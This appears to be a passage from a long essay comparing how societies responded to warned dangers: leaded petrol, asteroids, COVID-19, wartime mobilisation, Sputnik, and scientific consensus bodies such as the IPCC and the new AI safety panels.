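The US government nearly took a sensible middle course, which was to allow leaded petrol but keep studying its risks. In January 1926, a committee of seven experts reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that wider use might create a danger it had not been able to observe, and that small amounts of lead stored in the body might lead to chronic disease. It said the investigation must continue. The Public Health Service refused to pay for more research and left it to the industry. By the 1930s, about 90% of American petrol contained lead.

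The officials of 1926 have one good excuse. Until the 1940s, nobody could measure small enough amounts of lead to detect the effect of leaded petrol on ordinary people. Independent research might therefore have taken twenty years to reach an answer, but it is unlikely to have taken fifty.

### Patterson and the phase-out

In the 1950s Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, calculated the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. Lead from his surroundings kept contaminating the samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory and began to investigate where the contamination came from.

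Kehoe had argued that lead was a natural part of the environment, that people excreted about as much as they took in, and that the amounts in typical Americans were therefore normal. In 1965 Patterson replied that typical levels were not necessarily natural. From the chemistry of rocks and water, he estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. City air contained more than 1 microgram of lead per cubic metre, about 2,000 times the level before industry. Kehoe had put the safe limit at about 100 micrograms. He had based his reassurances on comparing exposed people with other exposed people, and Patterson's measurements invalidated that comparison.

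The phase-out of leaded petrol began partly to protect catalytic converters, which carmakers were going to fit to meet new limits on smog. Lead ruins the converters, so the EPA required petrol stations to sell unleaded petrol for new cars. Older cars would still have burned leaded petrol for years. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe drafting a separate rule to protect health in their first jobs at the EPA. They admit that they got the task because nobody else was available and most colleagues expected them to fail.

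In December 1973, after an environmental group had persuaded a court to force a decision, the EPA issued a rule to cut lead emissions by 60–65% by 1980. The oil and lead industries had predicted high prices and the closure of up to 50 refineries, but only one small refinery closed, supposedly because of the rule. The federal health department had also opposed the rule, partly because it feared drawing attention away from lead in paint. A lobbyist for a lead company had offered Hanson a much better-paid job.

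The EPA based its limit on lead in petrol on the 1970 Clean Air Act, which it read as allowing it to act without irrefutable proof of harm. This reversed Kehoe's rule. Three appeals court judges set the regulation aside in January 1975, and the full court restored it in March 1976. In the 1980s the EPA let refineries trade permits for lead, which saved about $250 million a year and gave the government experience with permit trading before it set up the sulphur market.

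From the late 1970s to around 2000, the share of American children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98%. Reductions of lead in food and paint contributed, but blood lead levels closely tracked falling sales of leaded petrol, and studies on six continents have found the same pattern.

Other countries took much longer. In 2002, 117 countries still sold leaded petrol, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). A UNEP partnership with governments and companies helped to convert refineries, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol, in July 2021.

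### How much damage did the lead do?

Even small amounts of lead harm children's brains, and in adults lead raises the risk of high blood pressure, kidney disease and stroke. The review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* concludes that no level is safe. UNEP estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths and saves $2.45 trillion a year. These estimates are rough, since UNEP ran the campaign and took the dollar figure from a 2010 study, as ScienceAlert reported.

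Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points. That is an average of 2.6 points each, and nearly 6 for people born in the late 1960s. Nobody would notice a loss of 2.6 points in one person, but it matters more across a population. If the average falls from 100 to 97.4 and the spread stays the same, the share of people with an IQ below 70 rises from about 2.3% to 3.4%, an increase of nearly half.

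### Does a correction after fifty years count?

Kovarik found that the lawyers who fought over the EPA's rule in 1974 knew nothing about the debate of the 1920s. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, the *New York Times* called the ban the first, although it had reported on New York's ban sixty years earlier. The officials who removed the lead were therefore responding to Patterson, to newer studies of lead in dust, and to the need to protect catalytic converters, rather than acting late on Clark's or Henderson's warning.

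Leaded petrol is better scored as two warnings. The United States made almost no use of the 1920s warning, apart from some factory safety measures and a few short-lived local bans. It used Patterson's warning fairly well, issuing a national rule eight years after his paper.

Judging the response to leaded petrol over the whole century makes it look misleadingly good. Americans burned about 6 million tons of lead in petrol between 1926 and 1985. If nobody had acted and they had kept burning 200,000 tons a year, roughly the rate in the early 1970s, they would have burned about 9 million tons more by now. By that measure, the phase-out has averted 60% of the harm, and the share grows every year. But the phase-out did nothing for the people whom lead had already harmed by 1976.

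### Asteroids: looking for a danger nobody has suffered

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel reported that a layer of clay from the time when the dinosaurs died out contained 30 times the usual amount of iridium in Italy and 160 times in Denmark. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids, so they proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had hit the Earth. In 1991 geologists identified a huge buried crater of the right age in Mexico.

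In July 1994 astronomers watched more than twenty pieces of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 strike Jupiter and leave dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. It was a harmless warning, and that month a committee of the US House of Representatives asked NASA for a plan to find dangerous asteroids. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre wide within ten years. It reached the goal around 2011, about three years late. None of the large asteroids it has found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

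Smaller asteroids could still destroy a city or a region. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020, but it did not provide the money. The search was receiving about $4 million a year at the time. By the deadline, astronomers had found about 40%. Small, dark asteroids are hard to see with ground-based telescopes, which also cannot look towards the Sun. In 2013 an object about 20 metres wide came undetected from that direction and exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The blast injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. Congress then raised the budget considerably.

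NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect dark asteroids by their heat. In 2022 NASA delayed it by about two years to pay for other missions. It has committed to a launch by June 2028 and has been aiming for September 2027. The telescope should find two thirds of near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres within five years, but may need a decade or more to reach 90%. NASA was supposed to reach 90% by 2020 and will probably do so in the late 2030s.

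The delay carries little risk. An asteroid at least 140 metres across hits the Earth about once in 20,000 years, so the chance of an impact in twenty years is about 0.1%, and most such asteroids would fall in the sea.

### The DART test

Finding a dangerous asteroid is useful only if somebody can act on the warning. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed the DART spacecraft, which weighed about 580 kilograms, into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The pair posed no danger to the Earth. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 32 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success. Rock thrown backwards by the impact added greatly to the push.

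A long warning makes an asteroid much easier to deflect. Suppose a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed along its orbit by one centimetre per second. Over ten years, the change in speed alone would shift the asteroid by about 3,200 kilometres. The push also changes how long each orbit takes, which roughly triples the shift to 9,500 kilometres. The Earth's radius is 6,400 kilometres, so this could turn a direct hit into a miss. With one year's warning, the same push would shift the asteroid by less than 1,000 kilometres.

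A recent alarm tested asteroid monitoring. In December 2024, astronomers discovered an asteroid about 60 metres wide, called 2024 YR4. By February 2025 they estimated a chance of about 3% that it would hit the Earth in 2032, the highest ever for an object of that size. Within days, further observations reduced the estimate almost to zero. By then governments had received a public warning, and nobody had spent much on a response.

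The search for asteroids has been cheap. DART cost about $325 million, and the United States now spends a few hundred million dollars a year on asteroid defence. No industry earns money from asteroids, and nobody has campaigned against the search.

### Comparing the three

| Entry | Acid rain | Leaded petrol | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of first credible warning | 1967 | 1922; 1965 for Patterson's evidence | 1980 |
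| Year of first binding measure | 1987 for the Helsinki Protocol in force; 1990 for the American law | 1924 for local bans, which did not last; 1973 for the American rule | 2005 for a duty to search; no duty to deflect anything |
| Share of the harm averted | Just over half of American sulphur since 1995, partly by luck; less for lakes | About 60% of American lead so far, all of it since the 1970s | Nothing to avert yet |
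| Irreversible loss | Fish populations, and many early deaths from fine particles | Millions of early deaths, and lower intelligence in several generations | None |
| Cost of acting | $0.5–2 billion a year in the United States | Less than a tenth of the benefits, by a 1985 EPA estimate | A few hundred million dollars a year |

The asteroid case does not fit the comparison neatly. The search has prevented no impact, because none of the asteroids found so far was going to hit. It has given people the ability to receive a warning in time, and the DART mission has provided some evidence that they could act on one.

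In all three cases the remedy left people's lives much as they were. Americans kept their electricity and their cars, and the search for asteroids required only tax money from the public. All three remedies also depended on measurement. Patterson needed a clean laboratory, the sulphur market needed a monitor on every chimney, and the asteroid search needs telescopes. In every case the first official response was to study the danger further. That was harmless with asteroids, because finding them is most of the work, but it delayed action on American sulphur by about a decade. With lead it was disastrous, because the government left the research to the companies that sold it.

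The cases differ most in who stood to lose. Congress won over much of the opposition to the sulphur cuts by giving power companies free permits. The lead industry kept its profits and its control of the evidence until independent scientists and a new agency took over the question. No one stood to lose from the search for asteroids, yet NASA will miss its second deadline by well over a decade. A lack of opposition made action easy and uncontroversial but did not ensure that it was prompt.

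## Can a late but fast response make up for lost time?

The search for asteroids may have fallen behind schedule because no asteroid had hurt anyone badly. Optimists can accept this and still expect good outcomes, because they argue that societies ignore distant dangers but mobilise quickly once a danger is concrete. On this view, a poor record of preparation is weak evidence of how people will respond in an emergency. If so, a society could waste most of a warning period and still come through well. COVID-19 is the best test of this view, because governments acted both very slowly and very quickly within the same year.

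### The slow weeks

Chinese officials reported an unusual pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and locked the city down on 23 January. A week later the WHO declared an international emergency. The threat was already concrete, because television news was showing hospitals filling up.

Some governments acted at once. South Korea approved a private company's test on 4 February and had tested roughly 100,000 people by early March. By then the United States had tested a few thousand at most, because the CDC's first test kits were faulty and other laboratories were not allowed to use their own until the end of February.

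Britain was slow too. By 13 March officials knew there were several times more cases than they had thought, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. The government asked people to keep their distance on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. A lockdown had already become unavoidable by the time ministers first considered one, according to the inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*. The inquiry's report found that the British governments "failed to appreciate the scale of the threat" (Ireland, 2025, *Government response to COVID-19 was 'too little too late', inquiry concludes*).

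Most Western governments acted only when their own hospitals were in danger, about ten weeks after the first report from Wuhan. A disaster abroad had not been concrete enough to make them act.

### What a week costs

Suppose a country has 10,000 infected people and the number doubles every 3.5 days. It will have 40,000 after one week, 160,000 after two and 640,000 after three, so each week of delay multiplies the infections by four.

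Infections also grow much faster than they decline. If a lockdown halves infections every two weeks, the country needs four weeks of lockdown to undo one week of growth. A government that acts late therefore needs harsher measures for longer. The Inquiry thinks that earlier restrictions might have made the British lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

If infections double twice a week and the deaths in an epidemic wave are proportional to infections at the moment people act, acting a week earlier would prevent 75% of the deaths. The Inquiry's estimate was lower, at 48%, or about 23,000 fewer deaths in England up to 1 July if lockdown had begun on or just after 16 March. This estimate came from a model by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London, which implies that infections doubled only about once in the extra week. One likely reason is that people were already seeing less of each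 other.

The Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson said that the Inquiry had treated speculative modelling as historical fact (GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). The Office for Statistics Regulation, the official statistics watchdog, partly agreed. In a letter of February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, it objected to the statement that modelling had "established" the 23,000 figure. Knock and colleagues had given a range, which works out at roughly 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths.

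The watchdog also learned from Neil Ferguson, who had presented the model to the Inquiry, that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded that "established" was too definitive. He said that the original paper had not made the point about voluntary measures clear, and that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model.

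It matters which measures the model moved a week earlier, because people also protect themselves without orders. An opinion piece in The Spectator Australia complains that the Inquiry hardly considered this, and notes that Sweden had less than a third of the 85,000 deaths that Imperial's researchers had projected for it without a lockdown. The statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from the dates of British deaths and concluded in 2021 that infections had probably begun to fall before the lockdown started. If he is right, the lockdown deserves less credit than the Inquiry gave it, and the advice and the public's own caution deserve more. The advice and the caution could also have come a week earlier, so the 23,000 is better read as a rough estimate of the deaths caused by delaying the whole response by a week.

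### A vaccine in 326 days

The fast part of the response had begun in January. The table counts days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence.

| Date in 2020 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 0 | Chinese scientists' genetic sequence appears online |
| 13 January | 2 | The American company Moderna and government scientists settle on a vaccine design |
| 16 March | 65 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
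| 27 July | 198 | Moderna and Pfizer begin their large final trials |
| 9 November | 303 | Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech report that their vaccine works |
| 2 December | 326 | Britain authorises the Pfizer vaccine |
| 11 December | 335 | The United States authorises it |

Developing a vaccine usually takes a decade or more, and the record before COVID-19, for mumps in the 1960s, was about four years. Researchers designed a COVID-19 vaccine in two days because they had already spent years studying the spike protein and mRNA. Almost all of the 326 days between the release of the virus's genetic sequence and the first authorization of a vaccine went on testing and manufacturing, which money can speed up.

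A company normally finishes one stage of development before paying for the next, because most candidate vaccines fail. The US programme Operation Warp Speed removed much of that risk. Companies overlapped the phases of their human trials with each other and with animal studies, according to the GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the US government's auditors. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, with an option on 500 million more (MLO's *U.S. government engages Pfizer to produce millions of COVID-19 vaccine doses* (2020)). It would pay only if regulators authorised the vaccine (FDAnews' *U.S. to Pay Nearly $2 Billion for Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine*). Pfizer started making the doses while the trials were still running (the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *HHS and DoD purchase 100 million additional doses of Pfizer's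 COVID-19 vaccine*), and would have had to discard them at its own expense if the vaccine had failed.

AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson, Moderna and Novavax already had large contracts (WHYY's *U.S. to get 100 million doses of Pfizer coronavirus vaccine*). Officials were buying several vaccines because they could not know which would work. If each of five vaccines has a 40% chance of being ready by the end of the year, the chance that at least one is ready is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. This calculation assumes that the vaccines fail for unrelated reasons. GAO notes that officials chose candidates based on different technologies, but all five targeted the spike protein, so they would all have failed if that was the wrong target. Two of the five, Pfizer's and Moderna's, were ready in December. The United States authorised Novavax's vaccine in 2022 and never authorised AstraZeneca's.

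The National Academy of Medicine's *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccines Under Operation Warp Speed* recommends the programme as a model for future emergencies. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the world spent $79.4 billion on developing, making and delivering the vaccines up to the end of their first year in use, including $42.7 billion on advance purchases. The total leaves out the cost of research done before the pandemic, because governments had already spent that money. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but anyone hoping to respond as quickly to another danger would also have to pay for the earlier research and start it years in advance.

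### How many deaths did the vaccines prevent?

Estimates of the deaths prevented by COVID-19 vaccines range from 2.5 million to almost 20 million. The highest comes from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* by Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), who modelled 185 countries, excluding China. They estimated how fast the virus was spreading in each country over time, then simulated the same epidemic without vaccines. When they fitted the model to officially reported deaths, they estimated that vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths by 8 December 2021. When they fitted it to all deaths above the normal level, the estimate was 19.8 million, or 63% of the 31.4 million deaths expected without vaccines.

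In 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues at Stanford estimated that vaccination had saved 2.5 million lives, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. Their estimate covers a longer period, from 2020 to 2024. About 90% of the people saved were 60 or older. In EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*, Ioannidis says that the early studies overestimated how well the vaccines worked, how long their protection lasted and how deadly the virus was. According to the Washington Times (2025), 82% of the lives saved were those of people vaccinated before they caught the virus. A third estimate, by J. P. Sevilla and colleagues, was 4.1 million. Benjamin and colleagues attribute that figure mainly to the use of reported cases, which miss many infections in poor countries.

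Watson and colleagues also counted people whom vaccines protected indirectly, by preventing others from infecting them. That explains only a small part of the gap, since 15.5 million of their 19.8 million were vaccinated people protected directly. Their assumption about behaviour probably matters more. They assumed that without vaccines, people would have met each other exactly as they did in 2021, when many countries were reopening because of vaccines. On that assumption, they estimated 31.4 million deaths in a year, or about 0.5% of people outside China. Peru, which recorded the highest death rate in the world, lost about 0.6% of its people in two years. Frightened people and governments would surely have acted before the whole world came close to that, so 19.8 million is probably too high. The researchers say they could not predict how people would have responded.

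Ioannidis's figure looks low, though. The WHO's European office estimated in 2024 that vaccines had saved at least 1.4 million lives in its region, which has about an eighth of the world's people. Both estimates can be true, since Europeans are relatively old and were vaccinated early, but together they imply that vaccines saved few lives elsewhere. A total of several million seems most likely. Even on the lowest central estimate, the vaccines were an excellent purchase, since $79.4 billion divided by 2.5 million lives is about $32,000 per life. Including the cost of later doses would not raise that enough to change the conclusion.

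The COVID-19 vaccines still came late. Subtracting the 11.6 million deaths in the first year of vaccination from Watson and colleagues' total leaves more than 6 million deaths before the first public injection. By the end of that first year, about 69% of people in rich countries were fully vaccinated, compared with less than 4% in the poorest countries.

### Aircraft, tanks and ships

Optimists often point to American production in the Second World War. In May 1940, as German armies overran France, the American army was smaller than Romania's. That month, President Franklin Roosevelt asked for enough factories to build 50,000 aircraft a year.

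| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | 6,000 | 19,000 | 48,000 | 86,000 | 96,000 |
| Tanks | 300 | 4,000 | 25,000 | 29,500 | 17,500 |
| Merchant ships, by carrying capacity in millions of tons | 0.6 | 1.2 | 8 | 19 | 16 |

These figures are rounded. The rapid rise began well before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. French and British orders had been paying for new American engine plants since 1939. From August 1940 a government corporation built factories and leased them to companies, so manufacturers would not be left owning bomber plants they could not use in peacetime. The country also had idle resources, with about one worker in seven unemployed in 1940. Factories had about eighteen months of preparation before the United States entered the war, and they still took until 1943 to approach full output. The buildup from mid-1940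 to 1943 took about as long as the AI takeoff that Davidson forecasts.

To mobilise so quickly, the US government halted civilian car production in early 1942 and rationed tyres, petrol and food. The economic historian Alexander Field argues that American manufacturers became less productive during the war because they were making unfamiliar goods and faced constant shortages. A country can accept these hardships when it is fighting for survival, but voters would be less willing to accept them for a danger they only half believed in.

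The Atlantic gave the Americans time to catch up with Germany. French factories were also raising aircraft output rapidly in the spring of 1940, but Germany defeated France in six weeks. France might have equipped itself well by 1942 if it had held out.

### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch showed that Soviet rockets were powerful enough to reach the United States, and many Americans took it as proof that their country had fallen behind. The United States first tried to launch its own satellite that December, but the Vanguard rocket carrying it exploded on the launch pad.

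Meanwhile the defence secretary had turned to the army's rocket team in Alabama, led by the German engineer Wernher von Braun. The team put the satellite Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958, 84 days after getting the order. It could move so quickly because it had proposed a satellite in 1954, though the government chose another project, and in September 1956 it had flown a rocket that could probably have reached orbit if the last stage had contained fuel.

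Congress also acted quickly. In July 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA, and in September he signed another that provided about $1 billion for education, much of it for science, mathematics and languages. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, more than tripled in a year to $134 million. But these measures worked slowly, because a student who started university in 1958 would not finish a doctorate until the mid-1960s.

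Americans also overreacted. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", but by 1961 spy satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. Eisenhower had doubted the gap all along, partly because of secret spy-plane photographs that he could not publish. The visible shock made people act quickly, but it did not show them how large the danger was.

### What the successes had in common

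| | COVID-19 vaccines | War production | Explorer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built beforehand | Research on mRNA and the spike protein | Car factories, and engine plants that allies had paid for | A tested rocket |
| Clear target | A vaccine that passes a trial | Numbers of aircraft, tanks and ships | A satellite in orbit |
| Buyer | Governments, in advance | The government, which also built factories | The army |
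| Time available | Months, because restrictions slowed the virus | Years, because of the oceans | Nobody was in immediate danger |

The first three conditions determine how fast a society can respond, and all seem necessary. HIV vaccine research has had a clear target and generous funding for decades, but scientists did not know how to make the immune system stop the virus. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing within about two years, but there is still no approved one. People who cite only the famous mobilisations are choosing successes and leaving out failures like this one.

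Even a fast response fails if the danger moves faster. Let M be the time a society needs to mobilise, including the time it spends hesitating, and L the time from the first concrete harm to irreversible loss. A late response can succeed only if

M < L.

Preparation shortens M, and slowing the danger lengthens L. Loss rarely happens all at once, so one has to specify which loss L refers to.

### A pandemic and the climate

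If a virus has infected 1,000 people in a country the size of Britain and infections double every 3.5 days, fourteen doublings would bring the total to 16 million, a quarter of the population, in 49 days. Immunity and fear would slow the last few doublings, so L is perhaps ten weeks if the aim is to avoid a catastrophic first wave. A vaccine that takes 326 days would arrive far too late, and even one that took the 100 days CEPI aims for would be too late.

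Distancing can pass the test because a government can order it in days. Britain locked down ten days after recognising the true number of cases, but most of L had passed before it recognised them. Distancing also lengthens L. New Zealand and South Korea kept infections low until most adults had been vaccinated, so for them a vaccine in 326 days was fast enough. The vaccine, which is the optimists' best example of a rapid response, therefore depended on distancing, an earlier and much cruder response.

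Climate change has a far longer L, but M is longer too. France took about fifteen years to move most of its electricity to nuclear power, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy that people use directly. If an all-out effort could cut the world's CO2 emissions from 42.8 billion tonnes a year to zero in a straight line over 30 years, people would emit about another 640 billion tonnes. At 0.05°C per 100 billion tonnes, that would add about 0.3°C to the present 1.4°C, so warming would peak near 1.7°C. M is therefore still shorter than L for a limit of 2°C, but already too long for 1.5°C.

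If the same effort had begun in 2003, when a heatwave killed about 70,000 people in Europe, warming would have peaked at about 1.2°C. The heatwave did concrete harm in rich countries, but it did not set off anything like a mobilisation. A heatwave looks like bad weather, which undercuts the optimistic view's assumption that people recognise the harm when it comes. Governments also had no single order they could give in response.

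A week's delay in responding to an epidemic multiplies infections by four, while five years' delay in cutting emissions adds about 0.1°C of warming. The effect of the climate delay lasts longer, though, because the temperature stays roughly where it was when emissions stopped, whereas infections fall again once people act.

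## Does action require an official scientific consensus first?

Before societies mobilise against a danger, they spend time arguing about whether it is real. Governments create consensus institutions, standing bodies that assess the science, partly to shorten this argument. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). If governments refuse to act until such a body has reported, a slow AI takeoff could be over before they start.

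### How the climate panel works

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors assess published studies and write three main reports in each cycle, on the physical science, on the effects of warming, and on ways to limit it. Every report goes through the same steps:

1. The 195 member governments agree on an outline and nominate experts, and the scientists who lead the report choose authors from the nominees.
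2. The authors, who are volunteers, write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it.
3. Experts and governments both comment on the second draft. The authors must answer every comment in writing.
4. The authors condense the report into a short summary. Government delegates then go through it line by line, usually for a week or more, and must all accept each sentence. The authors can reject changes that contradict the full report.

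The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors, drew on more than 14,000 publications and received 78,007 comments. A full assessment cycle takes five to seven years, according to AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026). The present cycle began in July 2023, and its concluding report should appear in late 2029 (Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029*).

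Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute the findings later, but it also lets governments cut what they dislike. In Berlin in 2014, delegates approving a summary removed figures that showed emissions by groups of richer and poorer countries. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer politicians read.

The ozone treaty's panels are smaller and quicker than the IPCC. A few hundred scientists write and review the main assessment, and governments do not negotiate its wording. The panel on replacement technology contributes to the four-yearly reviews and also publishes yearly updates. Early on, the panels worked even faster, reporting in 1989 and again in 1991, and governments tightened the treaty the year after each report. Their job is easier, since the treaty covers only about a hundred chemicals, while the IPCC has to consider most of the world economy.

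### Is consensus necessary?

Governments signed the ozone treaty two weeks before NASA had its first evidence of what caused the Antarctic hole, so they can act without proof of damage. They did have some expert agreement, though. About 150 scientists from 11 countries had completed a joint assessment of the ozone layer in 1985, and the delegates in Montreal broadly shared its account of how chlorine destroys ozone.

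Governments also agreed to the climate convention before they had proof. In its first report in 1990, the IPCC said that scientists would probably not unequivocally detect a stronger greenhouse effect for a decade or more. Governments signed the convention two years later, and agreed in its text that lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

Waiting for an official view can do harm when the official body is slow or mistaken. In March 2020 the WHO told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. That July, 239 scientists disputed this in an open letter, but the WHO did not plainly acknowledge airborne spread until 2021. Meanwhile, many governments put more effort into disinfecting surfaces than ventilating rooms.

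### Is it sufficient?

The IPCC has grown steadily more certain that people are warming the climate. In 1995 it found a "discernible human influence" on the climate. In 2001 it judged that people had *likely* (a probability of at least 66%) caused most of the recent warming. It raised that probability to more than 90% in 2007 and at least 95% in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. Over the same period, fossil CO2 emissions rose from about 24 billion tonnes a year to about 37 billion. Johan Rockström, who directs the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, says the science is already clear and the remaining gap is in political action (National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*).

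Consensus reports have still influenced some governments. In 2018 the IPCC concluded that holding warming to 1.5°C would require net CO2 emissions to reach zero around 2050. The British government then asked its climate advisers to reconsider the national target, and in June 2019 Parliament made net zero by 2050 a legal requirement. Treaties also tended to follow IPCC reports, but this is weaker evidence of influence because the IPCC often timed its reports for the negotiations. An official consensus probably helps most where politicians already want to act and need a target or a justification.

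### Does it help to tell people that experts agree?

Telling people that scientists agree changes what they think scientists believe much more than what they believe themselves, as the experiments on the tobacco and fossil fuel companies' methods showed. The largest international test, by Bojana Večkalov and colleagues (2024), had a similar result. It included 10,527 people in 27 countries, some of whom read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message improved people's estimates of the agreement by 0.47 standard deviations and strengthened their own beliefs by 0.06 to 0.10. It did not directly increase their support for public action.

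Suppose we pick at random one person who read the message and one who did not. With an effect of 0.47, the reader will have the higher estimate about 63% of the time. With an effect of 0.10, the reader will have the stronger belief about 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues argued, from an experiment with 1,104 Americans, that learning about the scientific consensus changes people's beliefs, which makes them more worried and then more willing to support action. The law professor Dan Kahan reanalysed the data and found that people who read the consensus message did not end up measurably more supportive than people who had not. Other messages do little better. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The approach that most increased support for climate policy, writing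 a letter to a child who would read it in the future, raised it by 2.6 percentage points.

A consensus message worked better for vaccination. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues found in 2022 that 90% of 9,650 Czech doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, while the public most often guessed 50%. Telling some of a sample of 2,101 adults the true figure raised their vaccination rate by about 4 percentage points, and the rate stayed higher for months. Vaccination may be an easier case, because a person can get vaccinated without persuading anyone else, whereas a voter who wants a carbon tax needs a majority.

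### A dispute over dates

Governments that dislike a panel's findings can challenge the panel. The Paris Agreement requires a global stocktake of the world's progress every five years. After the first, in 2023, governments called for a move away from fossil fuels (Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing*). The second will conclude at the climate conference in November 2028. The scientists leading the next three IPCC reports want governments to approve all of them by September 2028, before the stocktake concludes, but several governments want to postpone two of them to 2029, after it has ended.

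One of those scientists told Reuters for *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that agreeing on dates normally takes minutes. This time governments have failed to agree at six meetings since 2024. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the latest meeting, in Addis Ababa, on 16 October 2026 with neither the dates nor the budget settled. According to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions*, Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus had favoured 2029 for the two reports.

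Some countries, including oil exporters, argue that rushing the IPCC's reports would exclude scientists from poorer countries, who have to fit the unpaid work around their jobs. Kenya's representative makes the same argument, so it is not just an excuse made by oil exporters. But the group of least developed countries, which have some of the fewest scientists, wants the reports in time for 2028. Zambia proposed safeguards, such as not holding two reviews at once, to allow both wide participation and an early date. Russia's economy ministry objects that timing the reports to match the negotiations would endanger the IPCC's independence. Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, thinks that some countries are stalling.

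The timetable is one of several disputes at the IPCC. The United States, its largest funder, left in January 2026. Diána Ürge-Vorsatz, an IPCC vice-chair, complained in 2025 that delegates were challenging or deleting terms such as "fossil fuels" in planning documents (Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025)). The final draft of the COP31 pact only looked forward to an agreement on the timetable (ABC Color's *La COP31 lanza el texto final con ligeros cambios como última baza* (2026)), and governments did not adopt even that.

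If the reports are late, negotiators in 2028 will have to rely on those of 2021 and 2022. This would matter for newer questions, such as how far the world can reverse warming after passing 1.5°C, but much less for the basic decision to cut emissions. Aditi Mukherji, an IPCC author, defended a longer cycle in 2024 by saying that rich countries have no alternative to rapid cuts and that "we don't need another report" for that (Hindustan Times' *Even in the debate over the timeline of climate reports*).

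The dispute follows from the IPCC's requirement that every member accept its reports. This requirement gives the reports authority, but it also lets a few members hold up the work.

### Two expert bodies for AI

AI has two rough equivalents of the IPCC. The older one, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and produces the *International AI Safety Report*. About 100 experts write the report. Some 30 governments and several international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but cannot veto the text. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026, with shorter updates in between. *Time* reported that the United States supported the first edition but not the second.

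The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on AI risks before the evidence is clear, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for clear evidence, they may be unprepared, and for some dangers it may be too late. As a partial solution, the report suggests early-warning systems and rules, agreed in advance, that tie specific safeguards to specific evidence. This would resemble the ozone treaty's regular reviews.

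The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and has a broader remit, though it excludes military AI. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or employer. The panel must publish one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, without prescribing policy, and may add briefs on particular topics.

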